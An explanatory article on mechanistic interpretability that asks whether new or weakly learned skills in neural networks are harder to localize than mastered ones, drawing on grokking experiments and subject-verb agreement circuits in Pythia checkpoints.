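# Are weakly learned or emerging capabilities harder to localize than mastered ones?

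## What it means to localize a skill, and when a skill counts as weakly learned

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that are set by training, so nobody writes the part of a language model that matches verbs to subjects or the part that adds numbers. To localize such a skill is to identify the parts of the network that are causally responsible for it. This is a task in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what models do by studying their internal computation. Most of this work has studied finished models and skills they perform well. Whether localization gets harder when a skill is new, or when the model performs it badly, is a separate question that matters in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the jobs that most need internal analysis,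 including detecting intents that don't show in a model's outputs, such as deception, and verifying that a model lacks some capability. Both jobs are most useful early, while the intent or capability is still forming.

### The parts of a language model

The experiments mostly concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update at layer ℓ is

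h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) is the incoming vector and h′_ℓ is the same vector after the attention term has joined it. The attention term is the sum of several attention heads. A head moves information between token positions: it can carry the fact that a subject was plural forward to the place where the verb comes. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The values that a unit produces on a particular input are its activations. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons all count as components, meaning units that a researcher can intervene on. Since every layer adds to a running total, it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed.

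Much of the work on how skills form relies on Pythia, a family of open language models with unusually many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). They were saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, when the model has processed about 300 billion tokens.

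### How researchers find the components that matter

Subject-verb agreement is the standard small example. After "The keys on the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers measure this preference with a metric m, such as log p(are) − log p(is), averaged over many sentences. Then they interfere with the network and measure how m changes.

Ablation disables a component. The crudest version sets the component's activation to zero. This can mislead because zero may lie outside the range that the rest of the network normally receives, so the model can break even when the component was irrelevant. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) repeat this warning in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is less disruptive, because it keeps the component's typical output and removes only what varies with the particular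 input.

Patching replaces an activation with its value on a different input. The researcher runs the model on "The key on the cabinet", saves the activations, and then runs it on "The keys on the cabinet" with one component's activation swapped for the saved one. If the output shifts from "are" towards "is", that component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model uses it.

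Both methods need a fresh run for every component tested, and more if the researcher also wants to test the connections between components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 32,491 connections. Gradient attribution gets around the cost by estimating all the patching effects at once:

effect of patching a ≈ (a_patched − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the metric m changes with the activation a, and it can be computed for the whole network with two forward passes and one backward pass. Attribution estimates the effect of patching by extending a straight line from a single point. If the metric is flat around an activation's clean value but drops further away, the gradient is near zero and attribution scores the component as unimportant, even though patching it would have changed the output. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging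 the gradient over several points on the path between the two inputs. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, treat attribution scores only as hypotheses and check the top-ranked neurons by intervening on them.

This search produces a circuit, a small set of components and their connections that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. Both "small" and "reproduces" need a threshold. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance, and limit the search to 5% of the model's connections.

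Some researchers look for a direction rather than for components. A direction is a vector φ in activation space along which the model represents a concept or trait. The projection of an activation onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present. If the direction matters causally, adding a multiple of φ to the activations should change the behaviour to match. A probe takes less work. It is a small classifier trained to predict a property (say, whether the subject was plural) from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. A complex probe can also compute the property itself from unrelated signals, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on random labels. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is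 there. A good probe can help detect the property, but its accuracy alone does not localize a skill in the causal sense.

### How much of the skill a circuit holds

The usual score for a circuit is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit preserves on its own. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

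Here m(M) is the metric for the intact model, m(C) is the metric when everything outside the circuit C is set to its average value, and m(∅) is the metric when everything is set to its average. F = 0 means that the circuit does no better than this baseline, and F = 1 means that it matches the full model. F can also fall outside this range. Some components make the right answer less likely (Yao and colleagues found neurons that oppose agreement), and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. F also becomes erratic when the full model barely beats the baseline.

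Faithfulness (F) at one circuit size is weak evidence of how concentrated a skill is. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, therefore measures F at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If F reaches nearly 1 with only a few tenths of a percent of the connections, the skill is compact, meaning that it depends on a few components with large effects. If F rises slowly, the skill may be diffuse, meaning that it depends on many components with small effects, or the method may have ranked the components badly.

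Two further scores separate questions that faithfulness runs together. Necessity is the fraction of performance that disappears when C is ablated and the rest of the model, M∖C, is left alone. Sufficiency is the fraction that survives when only C works:

Nec = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / m(M)

Suff = m(C) / m(M)

A component can be sufficient for a skill without being necessary. If two heads can each perform the whole task, ablating either one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of zero despite being fully sufficient. Such backup is common enough that, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

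Yao and colleagues use a different sufficiency test, built on patching. They swap the circuit's activations for those from the sentence with the opposite subject and measure how far the output follows:

Suff = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

G is the gap in log probability between the verb form that fits the original sentence and the form that fits its opposite. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, the gap is +3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their opposites. Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ablating the circuit cuts the gap by 78%, to +0.76, and this percentage is the circuit's necessity. Swapping the circuit's activations moves the gap to −2.29, 83% of the way from +3.48 to −3.48.

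### Two networks with the same score

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have 10,000 components and get 95% of agreement sentences right, with m(M) = 4.0 and m(∅) = 0. Suppose also that the components' effects simply add up, although they don't in any real network. In A, five components supply 80% of the effect, while in B, 500 components supply 80% in equal shares.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
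| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Components that carry 80% of the effect | 5 | 500 |
| Drop in m after ablating one of them | 0.64 | 0.0064 |
| F of the best five-component circuit | 80% | 0.8% |

No behavioural test can distinguish A from B, but B's components are much harder to detect. Suppose each ablation result, averaged over 200 sentences, has a standard error of 0.05. Ablating one of A's important components then has an effect about thirteen times the standard error, while ablating one of B's has an effect only an eighth of it, which is too small to detect. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of sentences, so the researcher would need 10,000 times as many, or two million, to see B's components as clearly as A's.

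The count also depends on the unit, so a claim that a skill is diffuse is incomplete unless it names the unit. In the smallest Pythia model, Marks and colleagues needed around 1,500 neurons to explain half of the agreement performance. They also tried features, which are directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. Fewer than 100 units then explained most of the performance, including some error terms for what the autoencoder misses. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that many capabilities are highly localized to small sets of attention heads, but not to individual neurons. B's 500 neurons might all push along one direction, and a researcher who looked for directions would then call the skill compact.

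### What "harder to localize" can mean

B illustrates the most obvious sense: the skill is diffuse, so any short list of components misses most of it.

A skill can also depend on only a few components at any moment and still be hard to track, because those components change during training. This is called turnover: some components of a circuit are replaced by others while the behaviour stays the same. Tigges and colleagues saw it in Pythia-160m, on a task where the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head in layer 4 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens of training. It abruptly stopped at 30 billion tokens, but other heads took over and performance held. An accurate list of the circuit's components at 20 billion tokens would therefore soon have been out of date.

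Alternatively, the difficulty may come from the methods used to localize skills. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small and found that the effect of the same connection varies a great deal from one input to the next. When they reran the usual circuit-finding methods on repeatedly resampled data and with different settings, small changes produced very different circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers measure faithfulness also often change the scores significantly. Méloux and colleagues studied finished models on standard tasks, so there is little reason to expect more stable results for a half-formed skill.

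Poor measurement can be mistaken for either of the other two problems. Noise makes a compact skill look diffuse when it hides the large effects among the small ones. Noise can also look like turnover. Researchers often compare the circuits from two checkpoints by their overlap, the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in at least one of them. An overlap of 0.6 between two checkpoints is not evidence of change if two analyses of the *same* checkpoint also overlap by only 0.6.

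### Young skills and weak skills

An emerging, or young, skill is one that the model acquired recently in training, even if it already performs the skill well. A weakly learned, or weak, skill is one that the model performs poorly or unreliably, regardless of the stage of training. A mastered skill is one that the model performs well and consistently, and has for much of training.

Pythia-1B was already accurate at subject-verb agreement soon after learning it. At step 512 of 143,000, the model always favoured the singular verb, whatever the subject. By step 2,000, it got 99.0% of sentence pairs right, and Yao and colleagues count a pair only if the model gets both sentences right. The finished model scores slightly lower, at 94.8%.

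*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) gives several examples of skills that remain weak after extensive training. It uses BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with a minimally different ungrammatical one and checks which of them the model assigns a higher probability. Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scores 84% overall but between 49.6% and 63.8% on four constructions, where guessing would give 50%. More training does not reliably help. On one of the four, which tests reflexive pronouns such as "himself", a small GPT-2 model improved at first and then got worse as it processed more text. The weakness seems to come from a shortage of relevant examples. In an experiment with 100 million tokens of training data, replacing 1% of the data with text containing about 3,000 relevant sentences raised the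 GPT-2 model's score on the reflexive test from 37.2% to 78.9%.

Most skills are both new and weak early in training, so a study that compares an early checkpoint with a late one usually varies age and strength together. If the early circuit is larger, either could be the reason. The agreement skill in Pythia is a useful case because performance levels off early, so later changes inside the model cannot be due to the skill getting much stronger.

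Researchers also tend to exclude weak skills from their analyses. Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally perform a task well for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful. For one of their tasks, Hanna and colleagues dropped the items that GPT-2 small handled poorly. Tigges and colleagues note that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. These precautions are sensible, but they leave much more evidence about recently learned skills that are already strong than about weak ones.

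The published results point to four answers, and more than one may be right for different skills:

- New skills start out diffuse and concentrate later, as in some accounts of grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training data to solving unseen cases.
- Skills are compact as soon as they appear, and a researcher with the right method could find them at once.
- Skills spread to more components or move to different ones as they mature, so that age makes them harder to pin down.
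- The diffuseness of new skills is an artefact of measurement, which comes from applying tools built for strong behaviours to faint ones.

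## The view that new skills are diffuse: evidence from grokking

In grokking, a small network first fits all of its training examples while doing no better than chance on unseen examples. After a long period of further training with no visible change, its accuracy on the unseen examples jumps to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported the effect in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained twenty networks to compose permutations of five objects. Every network had memorized its training set by step 390, but the median network generalized only at step 64,050, and the slowest took 160,500 steps.

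Grokking is useful for studying localization because the skill appears in behaviour at a known moment, and the networks are small enough to analyse before and after it. The view that new skills are diffuse rests on a change at that moment, when a computation that used much of the network gives way to one that needs only a few neurons. But it is unclear whether the earlier computation was ever the skill in question.

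### From a dense network to six or eight neurons

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, used a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of three of them, always in the same positions, and the network gets no hint which three matter. The training set has 1,000 random strings, and the network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons:

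f(x) = u · ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sign of f(x) is the network's answer. Training minimized the prediction error plus weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Merrill and colleagues repeated the run with five random seeds, each with its own training set and starting weights.

To count the neurons in use, they ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them, weakest first, for as long as no prediction changed. If f_k is the network with only its k strongest neurons, the count is the smallest k for which f_k gives the same answer as the full network f on every input in a chosen set.

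This count fell by orders of magnitude just as the network began to generalize. It ended at 6 neurons out of 1,000 in three of the five runs and at 8 in the other two. Merrill and colleagues then traced these remaining neurons back through training. Until slightly before the transition, their average norm (the overall size of a neuron's weights) was close to that of the other neurons. Then it grew rapidly while the others' norm decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorization grew a little at first and later died out. They describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly and a sparse one that generalizes well.

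Eight neurons are enough for a simple reason. Three relevant bits can form 2³ = 8 patterns, and a single neuron can detect one pattern. For the pattern s = (s₁, s₂, s₃), take

h_s(x) = ReLU(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 2)

If the input matches the pattern, each product is 1, the sum is 3 and the neuron outputs 1. Any mismatch lowers the sum to 1 or less, so the neuron outputs 0. Each neuron's output weight is the parity of its own pattern, s₁s₂s₃. Exactly one neuron fires on any input, and its weight is the correct answer. On (+1, −1, −1), for instance, the neuron that fires contributes (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1. Merrill and colleagues prove that 2^k neurons suffice for k bits, and they also construct a six-neuron version for three bits. They suspect that their networks learned something like these two designs, though their only evidence is that the sizes match. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none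 of the five runs produced it.

The pruning count is a flawed measure of the skill, so this is weaker evidence for the diffuse view than it first appears. The surviving neurons must reproduce everything the network outputs, including its mistakes. Before the transition, the network's answers come mostly from memorized strings, so the count shows how many neurons memorization takes. It would be just as high if a small parity circuit were already present but too weak to affect the answers.

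A second measurement has the same limitation. Merrill and colleagues measured how often the six or eight neurons of the final circuit, taken from earlier checkpoints and run alone, agreed with the full network on test strings. Agreement became complete only around the transition. But the full network's accuracy was at chance before then, so even a perfect parity circuit would have agreed with it only about half the time, as would a useless one.

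Before the transition, networks mostly memorize, but they can also generalize a little. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers learning modular addition scored above chance on unseen pairs early on. The transformers' accuracy matched the share of test pairs that a network could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the memorized answer. The dense network had apparently learned that a + b = b + a, although nobody localized that small skill.

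### A general solution that forms before it shows

Testing whether the general solution exists before the jump requires a measure that separates it from memorization. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) built two such measures for addition modulo 113, where the result wraps around to 0 after 112. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of all pairs (a, b) and worked out its algorithm after it had grokked.

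The network treats addition as rotation. For a frequency k, it places the number a on a circle at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, represents a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and b in the same way.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values together and, following the angle-addition formulas of school trigonometry, combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle w_k(a+b).
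3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score that is a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over several frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would separate the candidate answers poorly, because some wrong answer would always score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and their peaks coincide only at the correct answer.

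Whether this skill is compact depends on the unit we count, as it did for subject-verb agreement. In the MLP layer, 433 of the 512 neurons were each tuned to a single frequency, so the computation involves most of the layer. But it uses very few directions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, the loss halved. When they removed those ten and kept everything else, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

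Knowing the five frequencies, they went back through the earlier checkpoints with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss that remains when only the five frequencies contribute to the output. It falls as the general solution improves, even if memorization still dominates the network's actual answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when the five frequencies are the only thing removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises once the network depends on the general solution for examples that it had memorized before. Such measures, which change gradually while a mechanism forms, go by the name of progress measures. They divide the training run into three phases:

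| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general solution was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs (passes through the training set) while test performance stayed poor. Test performance jumped during cleanup, when the weights shrank sharply and the network lost its memorized answers.

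Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the embedding and output weights were on a few frequencies, without separating the two solutions. That concentration rose sharply only during cleanup. By this measure alone, the network seemed to change from diffuse to compact at the jump, as the pruning count also showed for parity. But the restricted loss shows that, at least on modular addition, part of the compact solution existed before the jump.

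Restricted loss tests only the five frequencies that the finished network uses. Halfway through training, the general solution might have used ten or twenty frequencies and later dropped most of them, and restricted loss would not detect the extra ones. The experiment therefore shows that the final circuit was growing early, but not that the whole emerging skill was compact.

### Why training abandons the memorized answers

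Once a network answers every training example correctly, it is not obvious why it should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer with the full quantity that training minimizes:

L = L_pred + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

L_pred is the prediction loss, ‖θ‖ is the norm of all the weights, and α sets the strength of the weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which usually takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A circuit is *efficient* if it reaches a given level of confidence with small weights.

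Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a given level of confidence and a general circuit needs only 20. Their training losses are equal, but ½‖θ‖² is 450 for the first and 200 for the second. Gradient descent can therefore lower L by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one. Grokking follows if the general circuit is also slower to learn, because the network then memorizes first and shifts to the general circuit later.

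The general circuit is more efficient only if there is enough data. A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, while a circuit that performs addition can handle new pairs without storing anything more. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks that could only memorize, because their labels were random, with networks whose outputs came almost entirely from the general solution. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, and the generalizing networks did not. So there must be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

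This led to two predictions. The first was that a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. This happened, and test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero. The change occurred at a sharp threshold in dataset size, which did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The second prediction was that some networks trained near the critical size should end up with a mixture of the two solutions. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, and one settled at a test accuracy of 83%.

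In the first of these results, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking, the network's addition skill was old and had been perfect, but it stopped determining the output once memorization became more efficient. The number of active neurons would presumably rise again at that point, although Varma and colleagues did not count them. If it did, the density would come from competition between the two solutions rather than from the skill being new.

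More recent work partly supports the efficiency account. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits data from 297 runs that grokked and reports that the time to generalize falls with weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the weight decay cuts that time by about 36%. The time falls even more steeply with more data, as the theory suggests. However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular arithmetic with no weight decay while their weight norm kept rising, which contradicts the idea that a network must shrink its weights to generalize. Varma and colleagues already knew that grokking could occur without weight decay and called their explanation incomplete for that reason. They suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. Efficiency under weight decay is probably one of several mechanisms that can produce grokking.

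### Concentration depends on the optimizer

If weight decay causes the cleanup, a circuit may shrink more because of the training procedure than because the skill is maturing. Two studies from 2026 provide some evidence for this.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training a network at several strengths of weight decay after it had grokked a task with nested brackets. Without weight decay, the network stayed accurate, but the later compression of its weights did not proceed as before. At least after grokking, then, a network can stay accurate without the same compression. Since the experiment began after grokking, it cannot show whether the network needed weight decay to grok.

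Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, separated the two during the whole of training. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly a layer of 256 neurons shared the work:

PR = (Σ a_j)² / (n · Σ a_j²)

Here a_j is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights and n is the number of neurons. PR is 1 if all neurons have equal norms and 1/n if only one has any weight, so n·PR is an effective number of neurons. With the standard training method, PR was 0.997 when the network had just memorized its training set. PR had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, or roughly 150 to 170 effective neurons, by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and barely changed after that.

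The PR of 0.997 after memorization is weak evidence that this is another new skill that starts out diffuse. Random starting weights give all neurons similar norms, so an untrained layer of this size would also score above 0.99. The high value mostly shows that training had not yet changed the neurons' relative norms.

Sager and colleagues then changed the training method so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same magnitude. The networks still grokked and used the same periodic algorithm, but they ended with about 254 effective neurons instead of 154, and their test accuracy was slightly lower (97.6% against 99.8%). A network can thus master a skill without concentrating it. In the standard networks, weight decay shrank the neurons that received a weak learning signal until they hardly mattered.

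The effect may be small in language models. In a model with 30 million parameters, Sager and colleagues found that 24% of MLP neurons ended up nearly unused when the optimizer mixed weight decay into the gradient. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately and is commonly used for language models, the figure was 0.9%.

### A compact circuit behind a dense one, or a young skill that is really spread out?

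The experiments so far can be explained in two ways. A skill may be diffuse when it is new and concentrate later, or it may already be compact but weak, and masked by a surrounding dense network that belongs to a different solution. The number of active neurons would fall in the same way in either case, so measuring that fall cannot show which explanation is right.

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that masking happens. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 after replacing the correct answer with a random wrong one in up to 80% of the training examples. The networks memorized the wrong labels, and under such heavy noise they did poorly on clean test pairs. Liu and Lu then filtered each neuron's weights, keeping only the strongest frequency and discarding the rest. The filtered network was almost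 perfect on the test pairs. The discarded part, run by itself, still fitted many of the wrong labels but contributed little to correct answers. This suggests that the network had learned to add, but the memorized errors masked that ability on the test pairs.

However, the hidden skill was separable only in terms of frequencies. Liu and Lu also tried to extract it by keeping the most important neurons and deleting the others, but this recovered much less of the accuracy. The rule was spread over many neurons that also took part in memorization, so someone who searched for important neurons would have called the skill diffuse or missed it. The networks had also finished training, and their noisy labels kept memorization in place permanently, so the result shows that a dense solution can mask a general one, but not how often this happens to new skills.

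In another experiment, a newly learned skill does seem to be spread out at first. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) studied a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, while it learned to compute shortest paths. The network's final circuit needed only 10 of 18,240 connections. Yet the full network generalized to new graphs before those ten connections could do so on their own, so memorization cannot explain the difference. Training seems to have cut the circuit down from a larger one long afterwards. The same may happen in language models, since the subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia also shrinks after the model has learned the task. However, He and colleagues trained with a penalty that pushes individual weights towards zero, so here too the pruning may owe as much to the training method as to the skill.

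The sharp collapse in the parity networks is weak evidence that new skills are diffuse, because the measure could not detect a weak general circuit. The slower pruning in the shortest-path network is better evidence, but for the milder claim that a working skill may use more parts than it needs. A fairer test would search each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that solves *unseen* examples, regardless of what the full network answers. For the standard grokking tasks, this would show whether the circuit was small from the beginning or became small.

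### Measures that depend on the finished circuit

Even if the young circuit is compact, it may still be hard to find. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted and excluded loss for the early checkpoints only because they had already worked out which frequencies the finished network uses. Someone studying a network partway through training would have to choose among nearly four million possible sets of five frequencies, and the set the network ends up using can vary with its random starting weights. Liu and Lu's filter avoids this choice by taking the strongest frequency in each neuron, but they knew beforehand that the solution to modular addition is periodic.

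Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive a progress measure from a completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, so nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Someone monitoring a model during training doesn't yet have a completed mechanism to derive a measure from. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come. Researchers also haven't shown that the numbers from grokking apply to the pretraining of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the same examples.

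Jeong and colleagues found an exception. Their networks learned the multiplication tables of finite groups, such as the 120 permutations of five objects. The symmetry of such a table determines, almost uniquely, a small subspace of the embeddings in which a general solution can exist. For the permutations, this subspace has 16 of 120 dimensions, and they computed it before any training. When they confined a network's embeddings to the subspace, the median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Networks kept out of the subspace never generalized. In ordinary runs, the embeddings moved towards it long before test accuracy rose. Because the subspace is known before training, this movement can be used to measure progress as the network learns.

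The result also limits the masking argument. If most of the delay is a search for the right subspace, as Jeong and colleagues conclude, then for much of that time the general solution would be unfinished as well as hidden behind the memorized one, and even a perfect method could fail to find a working circuit. Computing the subspace in advance requires the task's full multiplication table, and most of what a language model learns has no comparable table.

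## The view that new skills are diffuse: evidence from language models

Yao and colleagues found that subject-verb agreement, a skill language models pick up from ordinary text, depends on hundreds of neurons when a model has just learned it and on a few dozen or fewer later. They searched each checkpoint afresh for these neurons. In earlier work on grokking, where networks learn a single artificial task, researchers mostly judged early checkpoints against a solution they knew from the end of training. Yao and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that a new skill in a language model can be diffuse, but it covers only one skill and holds for neurons but not for attention heads.

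### Counting the neurons behind agreement

The experiment followed Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds. The test sentences put a distracting phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", so a model fails if it simply matches the verb to the nearest noun. Yao and colleagues used 400 sentence pairs to find candidate neurons and a separate 192 to test them. At each checkpoint, they did the following:

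1. They scored every MLP neuron at the position of the subject word. The score is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the agreement gap, which is the difference in log probability between the right and wrong verb forms. To make the gradient less noisy, they computed it with the network's nonlinear functions frozen at their current values.
2. They ranked the neurons from the most to the least supportive of agreement.
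3. They intervened on the top k neurons together, for larger and larger k, and measured the necessity and sufficiency of the group.

The size of the circuit is then

k50 = the smallest k for which Nec(C_k) ≥ 50% and Suff(C_k) ≥ 50%

where C_k is the set of the k highest-ranked neurons. Testing every k would cost too much, so they tested powers of two and interpolated on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the weaker of the two scores is 30% for 16 neurons and 55% for 32. The 50% mark lies four fifths of the way between them, so k50 is 2^4.8, or about 28.

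The counts fell steeply in every model, though two of the Pythia-410M runs later rebounded:

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-410M, median of eight ordinary runs | Pythia-410M, seed 3 | Pythia-410M, seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 491 | 446 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 68 | 357 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 35 | 349 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 12 | 35 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 14 | 30 | 255 |

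The early set is diffuse only relative to the final one, since its 555 neurons are just 0.4% of the 131,072 MLP neurons in Pythia-1B. But its individual neurons are much harder to detect. If their effects simply added up, each of the 555 would contribute about 0.09% of the total on average, compared with 1.6% for each of the final 31.

Since k50 counts only neurons at the subject word, its fall could partly mean that the computation moved to other positions in the sentence. There is some sign of this in Pythia-1B, where the count under a stricter threshold of 70% rose again at the last checkpoint, probably because the finished model relies more on neurons near the verb. But a separate check suggests that the effect became more concentrated overall. Yao and colleagues took a pool of 1,024 neurons, ranked across positions, and measured how much it added to the effect of the attention heads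 alone. At step 2,000, the top 16 neurons supplied 12% of the added necessity and 18% of the added sufficiency. At the end of training, they supplied 52% and 65%. Scoring the neurons a different way gave similar figures.

### The circuit shrinks after the skill is strong

Most of the drop in the number of neurons came after the models had learned subject-verb agreement. The median accuracy of the ten Pythia-410M models was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end. Pythia-1B also lost a few points, and its final errors were on sentences where the distracting noun differs in number from the subject. The agreement gap, a finer measure of strength, barely changed in the smaller models (3.35 to 3.39) and rose by 8% in Pythia-1B. These changes are far too small to explain why the number of neurons fell by a factor of 18 in Pythia-1B and by a factor of more than 30 in the median ordinary run.

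The early agreement skill was therefore diffuse even though it was strong, so its newness explains the diffuseness better than weakness does. The experiment provides much less evidence about weak skills, because the published counts begin at step 2,000, when accuracy was already high. Necessity and sufficiency are unstable before then because calculating either one requires dividing by an agreement gap close to zero.

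The skill's age is also confounded with the model's. At step 2,000, the whole model was still early in training, so perhaps any skill would have been diffuse in it. Separating the two would require a model that learns agreement late. Seeds 3 and 4 come closest, because both had spikes in training loss long after they had learned the task.

Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement at around step 123,000 and then relearned it. Its set of agreement neurons had shrunk to 35 by step 50,000, but the set at the end of training had 255, only one of which was among the earlier 35. The recently relearned skill was diffuse even though the model had nearly finished training, which favours the skill's age over the model's age as the explanation. But this is a single run, and the loss spike may have disrupted much more than agreement. In seed 3, a spike at around step 83,000 left agreement accuracy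 intact, yet the number of neurons still jumped before falling again. None of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 was in the final set of 30, a change that agreement tests alone would not have revealed.

The neuron counts in the ordinary runs did not fall steadily either. Pythia-1B went from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000 and back up to 41 at step 50,000. Some of this may be estimation error, since 41 is less than double 21 and Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two. The set's membership was more stable than its size, with 20 of the 21 neurons still in the set of 41. In two of the eight ordinary Pythia-410M runs, the count more than doubled from its lowest point, from 23 to 48 in one and from 24 to 58 in the other.

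The drop was also quick. In Pythia-1B, 87% of the neurons left the set over about 2% of the training run, ending at step 5,000. If other skills behave similarly, a new skill may be very diffuse only briefly, and a study with widely spaced checkpoints could miss that period.

### Few attention heads matter even at the start

Agreement also needs attention heads to carry the subject's number forward to the verb. Yao and colleagues score each head by its necessity or its sufficiency, whichever is lower. At step 2,000, the top two of Pythia-1B's 128 heads, both in layer 15, scored 49% and 31%, and the next best scored 7%. By this measure, the skill was compact almost as soon as the model had it.

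The heads also did not generally become more concentrated, as the neurons did. The leading head's score rose to 67% in Pythia-1B. In the Pythia-410M models, the median score fell from 69% to 54%, and the score dropped in eight of the ten runs. If Yao and colleagues had studied only heads, they would have had little reason to say that agreement starts out diffuse.

The heads that contributed most changed during training. In Pythia-1B, a head in layer 13 had overtaken the two in layer 15 by step 18,000, and the original top head finished at 4%. The top head also changed in six of the ten smaller models, and the top three changed in all ten.

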